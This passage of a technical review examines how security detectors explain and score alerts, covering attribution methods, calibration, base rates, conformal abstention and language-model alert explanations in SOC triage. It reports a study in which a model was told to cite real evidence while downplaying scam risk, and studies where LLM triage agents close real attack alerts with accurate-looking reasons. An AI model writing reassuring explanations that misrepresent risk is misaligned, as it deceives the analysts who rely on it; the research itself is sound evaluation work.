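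DeepAID uses a different version of its method for logs, because log entries are discrete and ordered. The log detector DeepLog predicts each message from the preceding ones and raises an alert if the actual message is improbable. DeepAID first determines whether the anomaly lies in the last message or in the sequence before it, then replaces as few messages as possible. In one sequence of six messages, it replaced the last, "failed to transfer block", with one about a normal termination. In another, it changed the first message from an update of the block index to the receipt of a block. Han and colleagues suggest that the index had been updated without any earlier operation on a block, a pattern for which they had written no rule.

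Han and colleagues measured fidelity as the share of anomalies that the detector accepted as normal after they replaced the features in the explanation. When explanations used 10% of the features, DeepAID's share exceeded those of the other methods by more than 50%. This measure favours DeepAID because DeepAID searches for exactly such replacements. DeepAID was also highly stable, and both it and DeepLIFT were at least 100 times faster than the other methods. The test data had labels for the attacks, but not for the features that should have appeared in each explanation.

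The most convincing evidence for DeepAID is that it helped Han and colleagues find a bug in Kitsune, a network detector made up of many autoencoders. Kitsune had produced false positives with extremely large errors, and DeepAID's explanations showed correlation coefficients of about 10²⁸, compared with a normal value of 1. A correlation coefficient can't exceed 1, so the fault had to be in the software that calculated the features. After Han and colleagues replaced its approximate formula with an exact one, false positives fell from 1,556 to 79, while the number of attacks detected fell only from 66,597 to 66,476.

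Analysts can also attach a label such as "scanning" or "harmless" to an explanation, and an extension of DeepAID applies it to later alerts with similar explanations. In a test with five types of attack, Han and colleagues marked ten false positives as harmless, and the false-positive rate fell from 8.2% to zero. With ten types of attack and longer explanations, the rate was 2.2%. The test used labels from the datasets instead of feedback from analysts, so it doesn't show how well the extension would work with real, inconsistent judgements.

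### Rules for normal activity

An engineer who wants to know everything the detector accepts can extract a set of rules from it. This is usually done by training a decision tree on the detector's verdicts, but the tree needs examples of both what the detector accepts and what it rejects. According to *Genos* (2024), trees built from harmless data alone detect far fewer attacks than the original detectors. In one of Li and colleagues' comparisons, such a tree accepted every connection, including all the attacks.

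Their own method describes normal activity and treats anything outside that description as anomalous. It first builds a tree that splits the normal data by the detector's scores instead of by labels, so each branch holds one kind of normal activity. For each branch, it finds the smallest box that contains the normal data, which gives every feature a lower and an upper limit. It then moves outwards from each side of the box, querying the detector until the result changes, and sets the limit there. The final limits for each branch form a rule. If an event fits none of the rules, the limits it breaks are the explanation.

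For the workstation, a single box that covers ordinary hours might allow 0.4 to 0.9 sent and 0.2 to 0.6 received. The suspicious hour would fit inside that box, so a split is necessary. Suppose the tree splits the hours at 0.65 sent. Hours above that level need at least 0.4 received, so the suspicious hour breaks the rule, and the explanation is that too little data came back. A split at 0.4 received would put the same hour in the branch below 0.4, where no more than 0.65 may be sent. The explanation would then be that too much data went out. The choice of split can therefore determine which feature the anomaly is attributed to, as the choice of background examples can in SHAP.

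Li and colleagues extracted rules from four types of detector on three public datasets of network traffic. The rules agreed with the detector on 89.6% to 100% of connections, the best result of six methods in every case. But for one detector, the rules classified only 82.7% of normal connections as normal, which would mean about 173,000 false alerts per million normal connections. The researchers' summary gives a minimum of 97.15%, which is true of only two of the three datasets. With 10% random noise in the training data, agreement fell to 51.5% for the isolation forest, a detector that looks for events that are easy to separate from the rest, but stayed above 95% for the other three detectors.

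These tests used labelled attacks without known causes for each feature. *Rule Extraction in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Model Explainability* (2019) had already noted the lack of such ground truth and how few measures existed for comparing extracted rules. Li and colleagues instead show examples that they consider easy to understand:

| Attack | Limit for normal traffic | Value in the attack |
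|---|---|---|
| Flooding from many machines | Mean packet size above 101.68 | 57.33 |
| Scanning | More than 120 packets per connection | 1 |
| Database attack (SQL injection) | Mean size of returning packets at most 415.58 | 435.80 |

The scanning rule makes sense, because a scanner sends a single packet to see whether a port responds. The packet-size limit for the database attack is harder to defend, because the attack exceeded it by only 5% and a slightly larger reply could have many harmless causes. The researchers wrote the interpretations themselves and acknowledge that other security experts may not share them. *Dissect Black Box* (Zhang, Li and colleagues) and *Ano2Rule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) continue this work on rules for unsupervised detectors.

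### Selecting a suspicious subgraph

Some detectors examine a provenance graph, in which the nodes are processes, files and network connections and each edge is an event between two of them. A few minutes of activity can produce thousands of edges, so an explanation has to select a small part of the graph. *PROVEX* does this for KAIROS, a detector that predicts the type of each event, such as a read or a write, from the history of the two nodes involved. The error in that prediction is the event's anomaly score. The selection has five steps:

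1. KAIROS divides time into 15-minute windows and links suspicious windows that involve the same nodes into one alert.
2. PROVEX takes the 25 events with the highest errors in each window.
3. A method called GraphMask looks for a small set of edges that keeps the anomaly score close to its original value.
4. PROVEX adds up the errors at each node and selects up to 20 nodes with the highest totals.
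5. Two further methods examine the events at those nodes and rate the importance of nearby edges from 0 to 1. The developers treat a rating above about 0.7 as critical.

The second step can have the same weakness as a list of reconstruction errors. Each prediction depends on earlier events, so an odd event may distort the predictions for ordinary events that follow it. If those ordinary events have higher errors than the odd one, they may fill the 25 places and exclude it.

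Dhanuka and Rastogi tested their system, PROVEX, on one attack on one computer, from a 2018 exercise run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Of 118,635 events, 10,833 had errors above the threshold. The alert covered five windows, so PROVEX selected at most 125 events for closer study. The resulting explanation was that the web server started a command shell, which wrote a library file and contacted an outside address. This matched the known course of the attack, but the test used no injected anomalies to establish which edges should have caused the alert.

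Removing the edge between the web server and the shell lowered the anomaly score by 78%, removing the file edge lowered it by 52%, and removing the network edge lowered it by 41%. Each of these removals ended the alert by itself. Removing two low-rated edges lowered the score by only 3% and 1%. The three large reductions add up to 171%, so they can't be separate shares of the score. Removing the edge between the web server and the shell also leaves a running shell that no process started, so part of the 78% reduction may come from creating an impossible history.

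Dhanuka and Rastogi acknowledge that they did not measure stability, compare PROVEX with randomly chosen edges or run a formal study with analysts. Their claims about PROVEX's usefulness are based on intuition and limited feedback. Not measuring stability is a serious gap, because they had seen standard methods select different edges after small changes to the starting values. One of the PROVEX methods estimates how uncertain each rating is, but the reports for analysts don't include these estimates.

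They also describe a false alert after the attack, in which KAIROS flagged rare but harmless maintenance activity. PROVEX accurately identified the unusual edges behind the alert, but an analyst would still have had to ask the system's administrators whether they had scheduled the work.

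## What does a detection score tell an analyst?

An analyst has to decide whether an alert is worth an hour's work, even though an explanation can show exactly which features made the event look suspicious. That decision depends on how likely the alert is to be real and how much harm a real attack would do. The workstation alert comes with a single number, 0.90, which may not measure either of these.

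### Four quantities behind one number

A ranking score only puts events in order. If 0.90 is a ranking score, the workstation's connection should come before one that scores 0.70, and squaring every score would leave the queue unchanged. If 0.90 is a probability, it also means that about 90% of the connections with that score are malicious. Severity is the harm to expect if the alert is real, and it depends on the machine as well as the event. Uncertainty depends on how well the training data supports the score. A detector may output 0.50 because half of the similar connections in its training data were malicious or because the data contained no similar connections, and the analyst can't tell which from the score alone.

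Some detectors, such as the small neural network Santillana built in *VX-One* (2026), have separate outputs for the probability of an attack, its type (including "unknown"), and its severity on a four-level scale. He warns against multiplying such outputs into a combined score. For example, if two outputs both correctly give the probability of the same event as 0.5, their product is 0.25, even though the event happens half the time.

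### Ten attacks in a million events

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector examines a million events, ten of them malicious. It catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events, so on average it raises 9.9 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones. About 10 of 1,010 alerts are real, or 1%. The general formula, with base rate b, detection rate d and false-positive rate f, is

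P(malicious | alert) = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Raising the detection rate would hardly help, because even a perfect rate would add only 0.1 real alerts. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 for half the alerts to be real.

Stefan Axelsson described this problem in a 2000 paper on the base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) says that people still don't clearly understand how low a false alarm rate has to be. The term may add to the confusion. Axelsson used "false alarm rate" for the share of harmless events that raise an alert (0.1% here), but a reader could easily take it to mean the share of alerts that are false (99% here).

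*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes a measure that accounts for the base rate. It measures how much the alerts reduce uncertainty about which events are attacks, as a fraction of the total uncertainty. The detector in this example would score about 0.54 out of 1. That score may be useful for comparing products, but an analyst can't tell from it that 99 of the next 100 alerts will probably be false.

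### From 0.90 to 0.9%

The same arithmetic applies to the score of a single alert. Suppose the vendor trained the workstation's detector on equal numbers of malicious and harmless connections, and 0.90 was a correct probability for that mixture. The odds were then 9 to 1. In the company's traffic, only 1 connection in 1,000 is malicious, which gives base-rate odds of 1 to 999. The corrected odds are

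odds from the score × (base-rate odds in the SOC / base-rate odds in training) = 9 × (1/999) / 1 = 0.009

This is a probability of about 0.9%. Other scores change as follows:

| Score with balanced training data | Probability at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% |

The correction doesn't change the order of the alerts, so a SOC that uses the score only for ranking can skip it. It assumes that both malicious and harmless connections in the SOC look like their counterparts in the training data. It also requires an estimate of the base rate, and a count of the attacks that analysts confirmed leaves out the ones that everybody missed.

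### Measuring calibration

A detector is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Formally, for every score q, a share q of the samples with that score is malicious (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2021, *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*). A reliability diagram groups samples into bins by score and plots the share of malicious samples in each bin against the bin's average score. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the scores are too high.

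Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number:

ECE = Σ (samples in bin / all samples) × |share malicious − average score|

The Brier score is the average of (y − p)² over all samples, where p is the predicted probability that a sample is malicious, and y is 1 for a malicious sample and 0 for a harmless one. Lower scores are better on both measures.

Suppose a detector gives 900 connections a score of 0.10 and 100 connections a score of 0.90. In the first group 45 are malicious, and in the second 60 are, so the true shares are 5% and 60%. The detector's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.075, and its Brier score is 0.078. Another detector gives all 1,000 connections a score of 0.105, the overall share of malicious ones. Its ECE is zero, although its scores can't separate malicious connections from benign ones. Its Brier score is 0.094,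 which is worse than the first detector's.

A real detector can be well calibrated and still separate attacks from harmless events poorly. Santillana recalibrated Kitsune, a network detector built from autoencoders, and got an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037. But its AUROC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless event, was only 0.608, where guessing gives 0.5.

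Expected calibration error (ECE) can also hide errors on rare malware, because most samples fall into the low-score bins. Li and colleagues therefore also report a version that gives every bin equal weight. For DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features, ordinary ECE was 0.006 and the equal-weight version was 0.104. The equal-weight figure matters more in triage, since analysts mostly see the high scores.

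### Three ways to recalibrate

A vendor or SOC can correct the scores without retraining the detector by using samples with known labels to fit a conversion. In the formulas below, z is the detector's raw output before it becomes a probability, and σ is the S-shaped function σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ).

- Platt scaling fits p = σ(az + b), with two adjustable numbers, a and b.
- Temperature scaling fits p = σ(z / T). A temperature T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. With T = 2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75.
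- Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down as the score rises. It can follow any such shape but needs more labelled samples, since a step based on five alerts is mostly noise.

These methods normally don't reverse the order of two alerts, although isotonic regression can create ties. Recalibration therefore makes the score easier to interpret but doesn't improve the order of the queue. Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.50 at 0.50, so it can't correct for balanced training data, where 0.50 should become 0.1%. Platt scaling can make this correction because changing the base rate adds a constant to the raw output, which adjusting the intercept b can offset.

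### When attacks or software change

Every conversion from a score to a percentage is based on the samples used to fit it. If the detector gives a new malware family low scores, a larger share of low-scoring items will be attacks, but the conversion will still return the old percentage.

Li and colleagues tested the calibration of 24 Android malware detectors, which combined four neural networks with six ways of producing probabilities. They trained the detectors on the Drebin dataset and tested them on apps from VirusShare. The accuracy of one network, DeepDrebin, fell from 99.3% to 64.0%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.006 to 0.359. Temperature scaling didn't help, with an ECE of 0.363. The best version of DeepDrebin, which draws its parameters from a learned distribution and averages ten predictions, still had an ECE of 0.210.

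The change in base rate explains part of this collapse. About 12% of the Drebin apps were malicious, compared with 97% of the VirusShare apps, so a detector would have needed new probabilities even if it recognised each class as well in one collection as in the other. But DeepDrebin's balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on the base rate, also fell from 97.9% to 77.6%, so the apps themselves must have differed in the features it uses.

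In a second test, the researchers trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on each month of 2015 and 2016. For most detectors, averaging several networks raised balanced accuracy at first, but the gain faded. The averaged probabilities were more accurate than a single network's, but they also got worse on newer apps. Most detectors still gave most apps high-confidence scores even as their accuracy fell. The detectors did worse against deliberate evasion. After the stronger of two attacks, every version of DeepDrebin classified all 1,100 modified malicious apps as harmless, nearly always with almost complete certainty.

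Santillana found a similar failure in network traffic. ECE was at most 0.001 when the training and test data came from the same mixture of days, but between 0.39 and 0.45 for all the supervised detectors when the test data came from a later day. That day included port scans, an attack type missing from the training data. A base-rate correction can't fix this, because it works only if the attacks look the same and only their frequency has changed.

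### Letting the detector abstain

A detector can also decline to give a verdict and send the sample to a person. The simplest rule is to abstain when the probability of the most likely class is below a chosen level. Conformal prediction replaces this level with one derived from labelled calibration samples. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes the standard procedure for a 10% error rate:

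1. For each calibration sample, compute 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
2. Find the value that about 90% of these results don't exceed, for example 0.3.
3. For a new sample, keep every label for which 1 minus the probability is at most 0.3.
4. Abstain unless exactly one label remains.

If the probability of "malicious" is 0.90, the results are 0.10 for "malicious" and 0.90 for "harmless", so only "malicious" remains. If the probability is 0.60, the results are 0.40 and 0.60, so no label remains and the classifier abstains.

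The procedure guarantees that its set of labels contains the correct one at least 90% of the time if new samples are exchangeable with the calibration samples, meaning that their order carries no information. Drift breaks this condition. The guarantee is also an average over all samples, so it can hold even if the procedure misses every attack. If 1 in 1,000 samples is an attack, a set that always contains only "harmless" is correct 99.9% of the time.

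Transcend, a 2017 system for malware detectors, uses the same statistics to look for drift instead of relying on the guarantee. The detector classifies each sample, and Transcend measures how well the sample fits the predicted class. For a linear detector such as Drebin, a poor fit means that the app lies close to the boundary between malicious and benign. The app's credibility is the share of calibration samples from the predicted class that fit no better than it does. If 30 of 1,000 known malicious apps lie at least as close to the boundary as a newly flagged app, its credibility is 0.03. Transcend sets a credibility threshold for each class and rejects verdicts that fall below it.

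The original evaluation simulated drift by combining two datasets, which probably made drifting apps easier to spot. *Transcending Transcend* instead trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years without retraining. It also made the method fast enough to be practical. The original method retrains the detector once for every training sample, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time, while a version with ten calibration groups took about 36 hours.

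That version raised the average F1 score from 0.48 for all apps to 0.95 for those whose verdicts it kept. F1 combines the share of malware found with the share of flagged apps that are malicious, and ranges from 0 to 1. When the researchers used Drebin's raw probabilities to decide which verdicts to keep, F1 was 0.53. The conformal methods rejected about 26 apps a day on average, and an average company can manually label an estimated 80 a day.

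For two of the three versions tested, F1 among the rejected apps was zero, meaning the detector had correctly flagged none of the malware in that group. The researchers conclude that every rejected verdict would have been wrong, but this doesn't follow, because F1 doesn't count harmless apps correctly classified as harmless. Some of the rejected apps may have been of this kind, and analysts would have reviewed them unnecessarily.

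### Do uncertainty estimates find the errors?

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) reports a broader test on Android apps from 2021 to 2024. The researchers compared ten classifiers and four configurations based on Transcendent, the system from *Transcending Transcend*. Each month, they provided labels for up to 400 of the apps each method classified with the least certainty, then updated the method. They also set each month's rejection threshold from the previous six months' scores, aiming for as many rejections as labels.

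The method with the highest F1 never had the most reliable confidence ranking. For most classifiers, rejecting the least certain apps lowered F1 on the remaining apps. F1 rose for all four Transcendent configurations and one other method. F1 can fall even when rejection doesn't let more errors through, because it also drops when the classifier rejects correct malware detections. An analyst who reviews those rejected apps still spends time on verdicts that were already right.

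One method, CADE, treats an app as doubtful if it lies far from the typical examples of its class. In this test, its errors were concentrated among apps that looked typical. An analyst who relied on CADE's uncertainty score would therefore have reviewed many of the wrong apps. F1 also declined over time for every method and label budget, despite the monthly updates. The decline was much milder or absent on three older datasets, so the rate of decline depends heavily on the data.

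Santillana's results show that one abstention threshold won't suit every network. He left one attack type at a time out of the training data and had the model abstain when its highest class probability was below 0.5. On one dataset, the model abstained on 3% to 92% of the unfamiliar attacks, depending on the type. On another, it almost never abstained, and even a threshold of 0.99 raised the average abstention rate to only 17.8%. It labelled most of those attacks as normal traffic with near-total confidence. Retraining with labelled examples of the missing type worked much better. For port scans, it raised AUROC from 0.43, which is worse than guessing, to 0.99.

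### When is an alert worth reviewing?

A probability becomes a decision only when it is combined with costs. Suppose closing a real attack costs C_miss and reviewing a harmless event costs C_review. If the probability of an attack is p, closing the alert has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_review. Escalation is cheaper when

p > C_review / (C_review + C_miss)

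If a missed attack is 500 times as harmful as a needless review, the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2%. The workstation alert, at 0.9%, is well above it, so it merits a review even though it is probably false. On average, closing it would do as much harm as 4.5 needless reviews, while escalating it would do about as much as one.

A probability of 0.2% corresponds to a score of about 0.67 on the detector's original scale, so the SOC's current threshold of 0.80 is too high for these costs. Lowering it to 0.67 would also catch connections to a rare destination with regular timing but no new process, which score 0.70. If the scores were true probabilities, a threshold of 0.80 would imply that a needless review costs four times as much as a missed attack, which few managers would accept.

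The formula assumes that a review always finds the attack and that somebody has time to do it. If analysts can't review every alert above the threshold, they should start with those where review prevents the largest expected loss. That loss depends on the severity of an attack as well as its probability, so an alert with a 1% probability on the server that manages everyone's passwords may deserve attention before one with a 5% probability on a guest laptop.

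### Matching the display to the decision

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes showing analysts a calibrated probability, an uncertainty label and a recommendation that weighs missed attacks against false alarms. Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated the effect on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of network traffic, using logistic regression and a random forest. They treated each network flow as an alert and weighted a missed attack ten times as heavily as a false alarm, which gives a probability threshold of 0.091.

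The study compared three rules for escalating alerts. The baseline escalates at a raw score of 0.5. The "misaligned" rule represents an analyst who sees raw confidence and escalates only at 0.7. The "aligned" rule uses calibrated probabilities and a threshold of 0.091.

| Model and rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
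| Logistic regression, misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression, aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest, baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest, misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest, aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The aligned rule cut costs by a factor of about 6 for logistic regression and 15 for the random forest. Chowdhury and Tanvir attribute this to the display, but no analyst saw one. The calibration and the threshold changed together, so their separate effects are unknown, and a much lower threshold would probably reduce missed attacks whatever the screen showed. The misaligned rule slightly lowered the random forest's cost.

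The official UNSW-NB15 test set, which the two researchers appear to have used, contains 45,332 attacks and 37,000 harmless flows by Santillana's count. On that set, the simpler rule of escalating every flow would have a total cost of 37,000, less than the aligned rule's cost with logistic regression. More than half of the simulated alerts were real attacks, so the savings are weak evidence of what to expect in a SOC where only 1% of alerts are.

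The uncertainty label adds nothing to these results. It marks probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55 as highly uncertain, and a safety rule escalates those alerts. They are all far above the cost threshold of 0.091 and would be escalated anyway, so the rule never changes a decision. The label also just restates the probability, so an unfamiliar attack that the model scores at 0.01 would be labelled "low uncertainty", although the training data may have contained nothing like it.

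Chowdhury and Tanvir plan to test the displays on 25 students and 15 practitioners, who would each triage the same alerts with all three. The study would record their decisions, how long they took and, optionally, how confident they felt. It could show whether the aligned display helps overall, but not whether people understand a percentage better than a band or a verbal label, because that display changes several things at once. Testing that would mean keeping the recommendation fixed and varying only the wording. For the workstation, the versions might be "0.9%", "9 in 1,000" and "low probability". All three are accurate, but an analyst who reads "low" may close an alert that is worth reviewing given the SOC's own costs.

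## Can explanations written by language models be believed?

Some tools use a language model, software that generates text, to add a few sentences to an alert's score and attributions explaining why the alert matters. How to check those sentences depends on the model's job. A reporting model describes a result that another detector has already produced. For the workstation alert, it would receive the score of 0.90 and the attributions for regular timing, rare destination and new process, and turn them into a paragraph. An investigating model searches the logs itself, decides whether to close or escalate the alert, and writes out its reasons.

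### What fidelity means for text

A written explanation, like an attribution, can be faithful to the detector and still support a wrong verdict. Its statements must also be grounded, meaning that they refer to evidence that exists in the data. A statement such as "The workstation contacts a rare server every ten minutes" can be correct and grounded even if the detector raised the alert for a different reason.

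An explanation written by a reporting model can be believed only if the text matches the attributions and the attributions match the detector. If SHAP ranks regular timing highest but the text names the new process as the main reason, the error is in the text. If the text repeats the attributions exactly but they came from an unstable run of LIME, comparing the text with the attributions won't reveal the error.

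An investigating model's explanation can't be checked against a separate list of attributions. The same network generates the verdict and the reasons, and nothing guarantees that the reasons match the computation behind the verdict. Suppose the model escalates the workstation alert and cites the ten-minute intervals, but would have closed the alert if the program had been named "backup.exe" instead of "sync_keys.exe". The intervals are real, but the explanation omits the name, which changed the decision. Changing the name and running the model again would test for this.

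### Explanations of attacks that models found

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as investigators on AuditBench, a set of 51 attack and harmless scenarios recorded in Linux and Windows logs. The models had to triage alerts and detect attackers keeping access to a machine (persistence), moving to other machines (lateral movement) and stealing data (exfiltration). Each model was instructed to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

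The researchers knew the steps in each attack because they had either staged it or matched it to the dataset's official record. Gemini 2.5 Pro condensed those steps and a standard description of the technique into one paragraph. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated how well that paragraph supported the model's explanation on a scale from 1 to 5. It gave higher scores for relevant behaviour and file names, and lower scores for contradictions or irrelevant details. The average score was 3.79 for triage, 4.23 for exfiltration, 4.42 for persistence and 4.64 for lateral movement.

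These scores compare the text with the attack, so they measure correctness but not fidelity. A model that flagged the right activity only because of an odd file name could still score 5 by describing the attack accurately.

The average scores also cover only true positives, which can make a weak detector look good. GPT-5's explanations of lateral movement scored a perfect 5.00, but it found only 2 of 24 instances when working from the condensed logs. In the triage task, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 116 of 145 harmless portions of one dataset, and its explanations for those were not scored. An analyst reading a new alert doesn't yet know whether it is a true positive, so the averages don't indicate how far to trust its explanation.

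To check the model judge, two of the researchers rated 30 explanations themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.409 between the two researchers and 0.575 between the judge and their consensus. In both cases, 93.3% of the ratings were within one point of each other, but that is easy to achieve if most ratings are 4 or 5. The judge and the model that wrote the reference paragraphs were both Gemini models, as were two of the five models under test. Those two had the lowest triage scores, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. The check supports the general finding that explanations of detected attacks are mostly right, but it is too small to justify choosing one model over another because of a few tenths of a point.

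### Real evidence for a wrong conclusion

An explanation can cite only real evidence and still be wrong. Anand and colleagues checked the models' explanations against the logs for 19 false positives that at least four of the five models shared. The explanations relied heavily on the names of files, scripts or tasks in 18 cases and cited the sequence of events in 17. GPT-5, for example, inferred from the name of a batch file, "DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat", that it deleted security logs. The file was real and had run, but the dataset's creators had labelled the activity harmless. Four of the 19 cases were hard to judge without knowing the organisation, so some of these alerts might have been worth asking the administrators about.

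An, Ng and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of error with a reporting model in *Grounded but Misleading*. In their test system, VEXA, a detector classified messages as scams and a version of SHAP picked out up to ten influential words. GPT-5.2 then wrote explanations from those words. For some explanations, the researchers told it to cite the evidence but play down the risk. One message announced that a bank account had been suspended and demanded an immediate update of the account details. The distorted explanation mentioned both but called them a routine security procedure.

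The researchers collected 252 ratings from 28 people on explanations of 18 scam messages. Explanations that cited the detector's words scored as follows, on a scale of 1 to 5:

| Rating | Explanation conveyed the risk | Explanation played down the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived grounding | 3.89 | 3.66 |
| Helpfulness | 4.27 | 3.00 |
| Reasoning support | 3.92 | 3.14 |

The difference in perceived grounding was not statistically significant, though a study of this size could easily have missed a real one. Perceived helpfulness clearly fell, so the readers were not completely fooled. They were members of the public, mostly recruited through university mailing lists and online channels, rather than SOC analysts, who could have looked up the sender or checked other logs.

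Participants never saw which words the detector had used, so they could judge only whether an explanation seemed to be based on the message. Explanations that conveyed the risk scored 3.96 for perceived grounding when written without the detector's words, slightly higher than when written with them. The gap between grounding and helpfulness was even wider among model judges, with Gemini 2.5 Pro giving the distorted explanations 4.50 for grounding and 1.50 for helpfulness. A vendor that checks only whether its explanations cite evidence could therefore approve text that turns a warning into reassurance. It is unknown how often models produce such text without being instructed to mislead.

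### Alerts that models closed

The most dangerous explanation in triage is a convincing reason to close the alert for a real attack, because nobody may look at it again. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured how often this happens in a simulated company with 26 types of attack. A language model received an alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and facts about the people and machines involved. It returned a verdict, a confidence level and the identifiers of the events it relied on. A verdict of "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert.

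| Triage | False alarms a day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32.7 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |

The models closed about 90% of the false alarms, which would save a SOC a lot of work. They also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that contained evidence of an attack. Some attacks stayed in the queue because they had raised several alerts, but 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected disappeared from it.

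Every event cited in the answers appeared in the material, and a second run gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts, so a check of citations and consistency would not have caught these errors. The environment was simulated, so the exact rates may not apply to a real SOC, but the test shows that a model can cite evidence accurately and still close alerts caused by attacks.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, looked for the causes of such errors in the investigations themselves. They gave GPT-4.1 access to a working SIEM filled with recorded data and had it triage 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. They compared five ways of organising the work, from a single pass with a few searches to repeated investigations and self-review. The simplest approach did best, but every approach dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts,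 and the worst dismissed 70.2%.

Dismissals often followed searches that found nothing. With ReAct, an approach in which the model uses each result to choose its next search, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An explanation such as "no related activity found" may therefore accurately describe the search, but it supports closing the alert only if the search covered the right machines, accounts and times. Attacks that leave few traces could cause both the empty searches and the dismissals, so better searching might not prevent all of these dismissals.

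Asking the model to check its own work made its decisions worse overall. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. Another, in which the model wrote and answered its own checking questions, corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In the first form, the model made 74 of the 95 changes without seeing any new record, so it had mostly reinterpreted what it had already read.

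Summaries written after an incident have similar problems. *DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Kramer and co-authors, which found that fully automatic incident summaries often left out key details and introduced factual errors, and that summaries made with human involvement were more reliable.

### Structured inputs and citations

One remedy is to restrict what the model has to write about. In DeepFaith, a reporting model never interprets raw logs. Other software estimates the stage of the attack, chooses a response and selects the relevant events and times. DeepFaith turns these into labelled text fields, and the language model writes a report from them. A checker then splits the report into single claims and calculates

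F = claims that match the supplied evidence / all claims

If F is below 0.8, the model writes the report again. The average F was 0.92, compared with 0.68 for the same language model without this structure, so unsupported claims fell from 32% to 8%. Part of the gain comes from this final check, which rejects reports using the same measure as the evaluation. Without the check, F was still 0.86.

Phan and colleagues call F "faithfulness", but it measures only how well the report matches what the other software supplied. If that software wrongly identifies data theft, a report that repeats the error in full gets a perfect score. The matching may also be imprecise. A template that copied the fields into fixed sentences scored 0.72, although almost everything it wrote should have matched. In the researchers' example, a report passes with an F of 0.83, the score a report would get if one in six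 of its claims were unsupported. If an unsupported claim names the wrong machine, the SOC could disconnect a healthy computer.

Models that investigate alerts need a different control because they select their own evidence. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) propose one for money-laundering alerts. The system retrieves transactions, customer details, bank policies and earlier cases, each with a permanent identifier. The model must cite an item for every important claim, and must separately list evidence against its recommendation and any missing evidence. A reviewer can then open each cited item and check whether it supports the claim.

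On synthetic data, Torres and colleagues report scores of 0.98 for the validity of citations and 0.88 for how well the evidence supported the text. The gap suggests that some citations lead to a real item that doesn't support the claim. In a SOC, citations also wouldn't reveal evidence that the model failed to retrieve. Requiring the model to list missing evidence helps, since "no login records searched" gives an analyst something to follow up, but the model may not recognise what it has missed.

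### Changing the evidence

Counterfactual checks come closest to testing whether an investigating model's reasons are faithful. Torres and colleagues make a small, plausible change to an alert, such as removing the link to a high-risk business partner. They then check whether the recommendation changes as expected and whether the new explanation stops citing the removed item. The score for this kind of fidelity was 0.76, the lowest of the three.

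The change in the recommendation is more informative than the change in the explanation, because a model can easily stop citing an item that is no longer in its input, whatever role the item played before. If an explanation names the partner as decisive but the recommendation stays the same without the partner, the explanation was probably unfaithful.

The same method could apply to security alerts. Suppose a model escalates the workstation alert, and the main reason in its explanation is the rare destination. An engineer could edit a copy of the data so that 200 other machines also contact the server, then run the model again. If the model still escalates the alert, and the main reason in its explanation is now the new process, the rare destination was not necessary for the verdict.

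This check has the same two weaknesses as removal tests on features. A second piece of evidence may be enough to produce the same verdict, and the edited records may be impossible, such as a session without the login that opened it. Verdicts can also vary by chance. Canale notes that Gemini 4 was not fully repeatable even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, so the engineer should first rerun the unedited alert several times. Torres and colleagues tested their method on synthetic financial data, so its score of 0.76 may not carry over to logs of processes and network connections.

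### A second model as reviewer

Tsegai and colleagues responded to the failure of self-review by dividing the work. In their system, AIDA, one model investigates and commits to a verdict with cited evidence. A second model challenges the verdict without access to the first one's private reasoning. A third decides between them or requests more evidence. The third model's instructions set a stricter standard for closing an alert, which requires either positive evidence of harmless activity or a sufficiently complete search.

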